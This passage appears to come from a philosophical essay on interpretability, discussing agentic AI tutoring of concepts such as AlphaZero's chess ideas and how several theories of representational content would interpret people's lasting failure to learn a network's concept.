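Failure to learn a concept is harder to interpret than success, because the student may have had too few examples or a poor teacher. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero saw only its moves. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should instead talk with the learner, track what she understands and choose its next example based on that. They imagine a chess tutor that names a new concept, sets puzzles on it and answers questions about it. They warn that such teaching would be hard to evaluate, because every learner would have a different conversation.

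Training a network on the same examples that people had failed to learn from would help to rule out bad examples as the cause. If the network learned to sort new commas, the examples must have contained a usable pattern. The failure would then be due to a limit in the people, though perhaps only one of memory. A rule with 500 exceptions is hard to learn even if each exception is easy to understand, and a person who could consult a written list might apply it without difficulty.

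The five views would interpret a lasting failure to learn differently. Someone who thinks that content needs a concept would expect it, but so would anyone who thinks that F mixes unrelated properties. A teleological theorist would treat it as a fact about human learners that has no bearing on what F represents. Egan would conclude that F needs a mathematical description instead of a familiar gloss. A nonconceptualist could say that F's content has a form that thoughts cannot take, but would first have to show that F has a content. Cappelen and Dever would have to show this too, and that people failed because of the content itself rather than the amount they had to remember.
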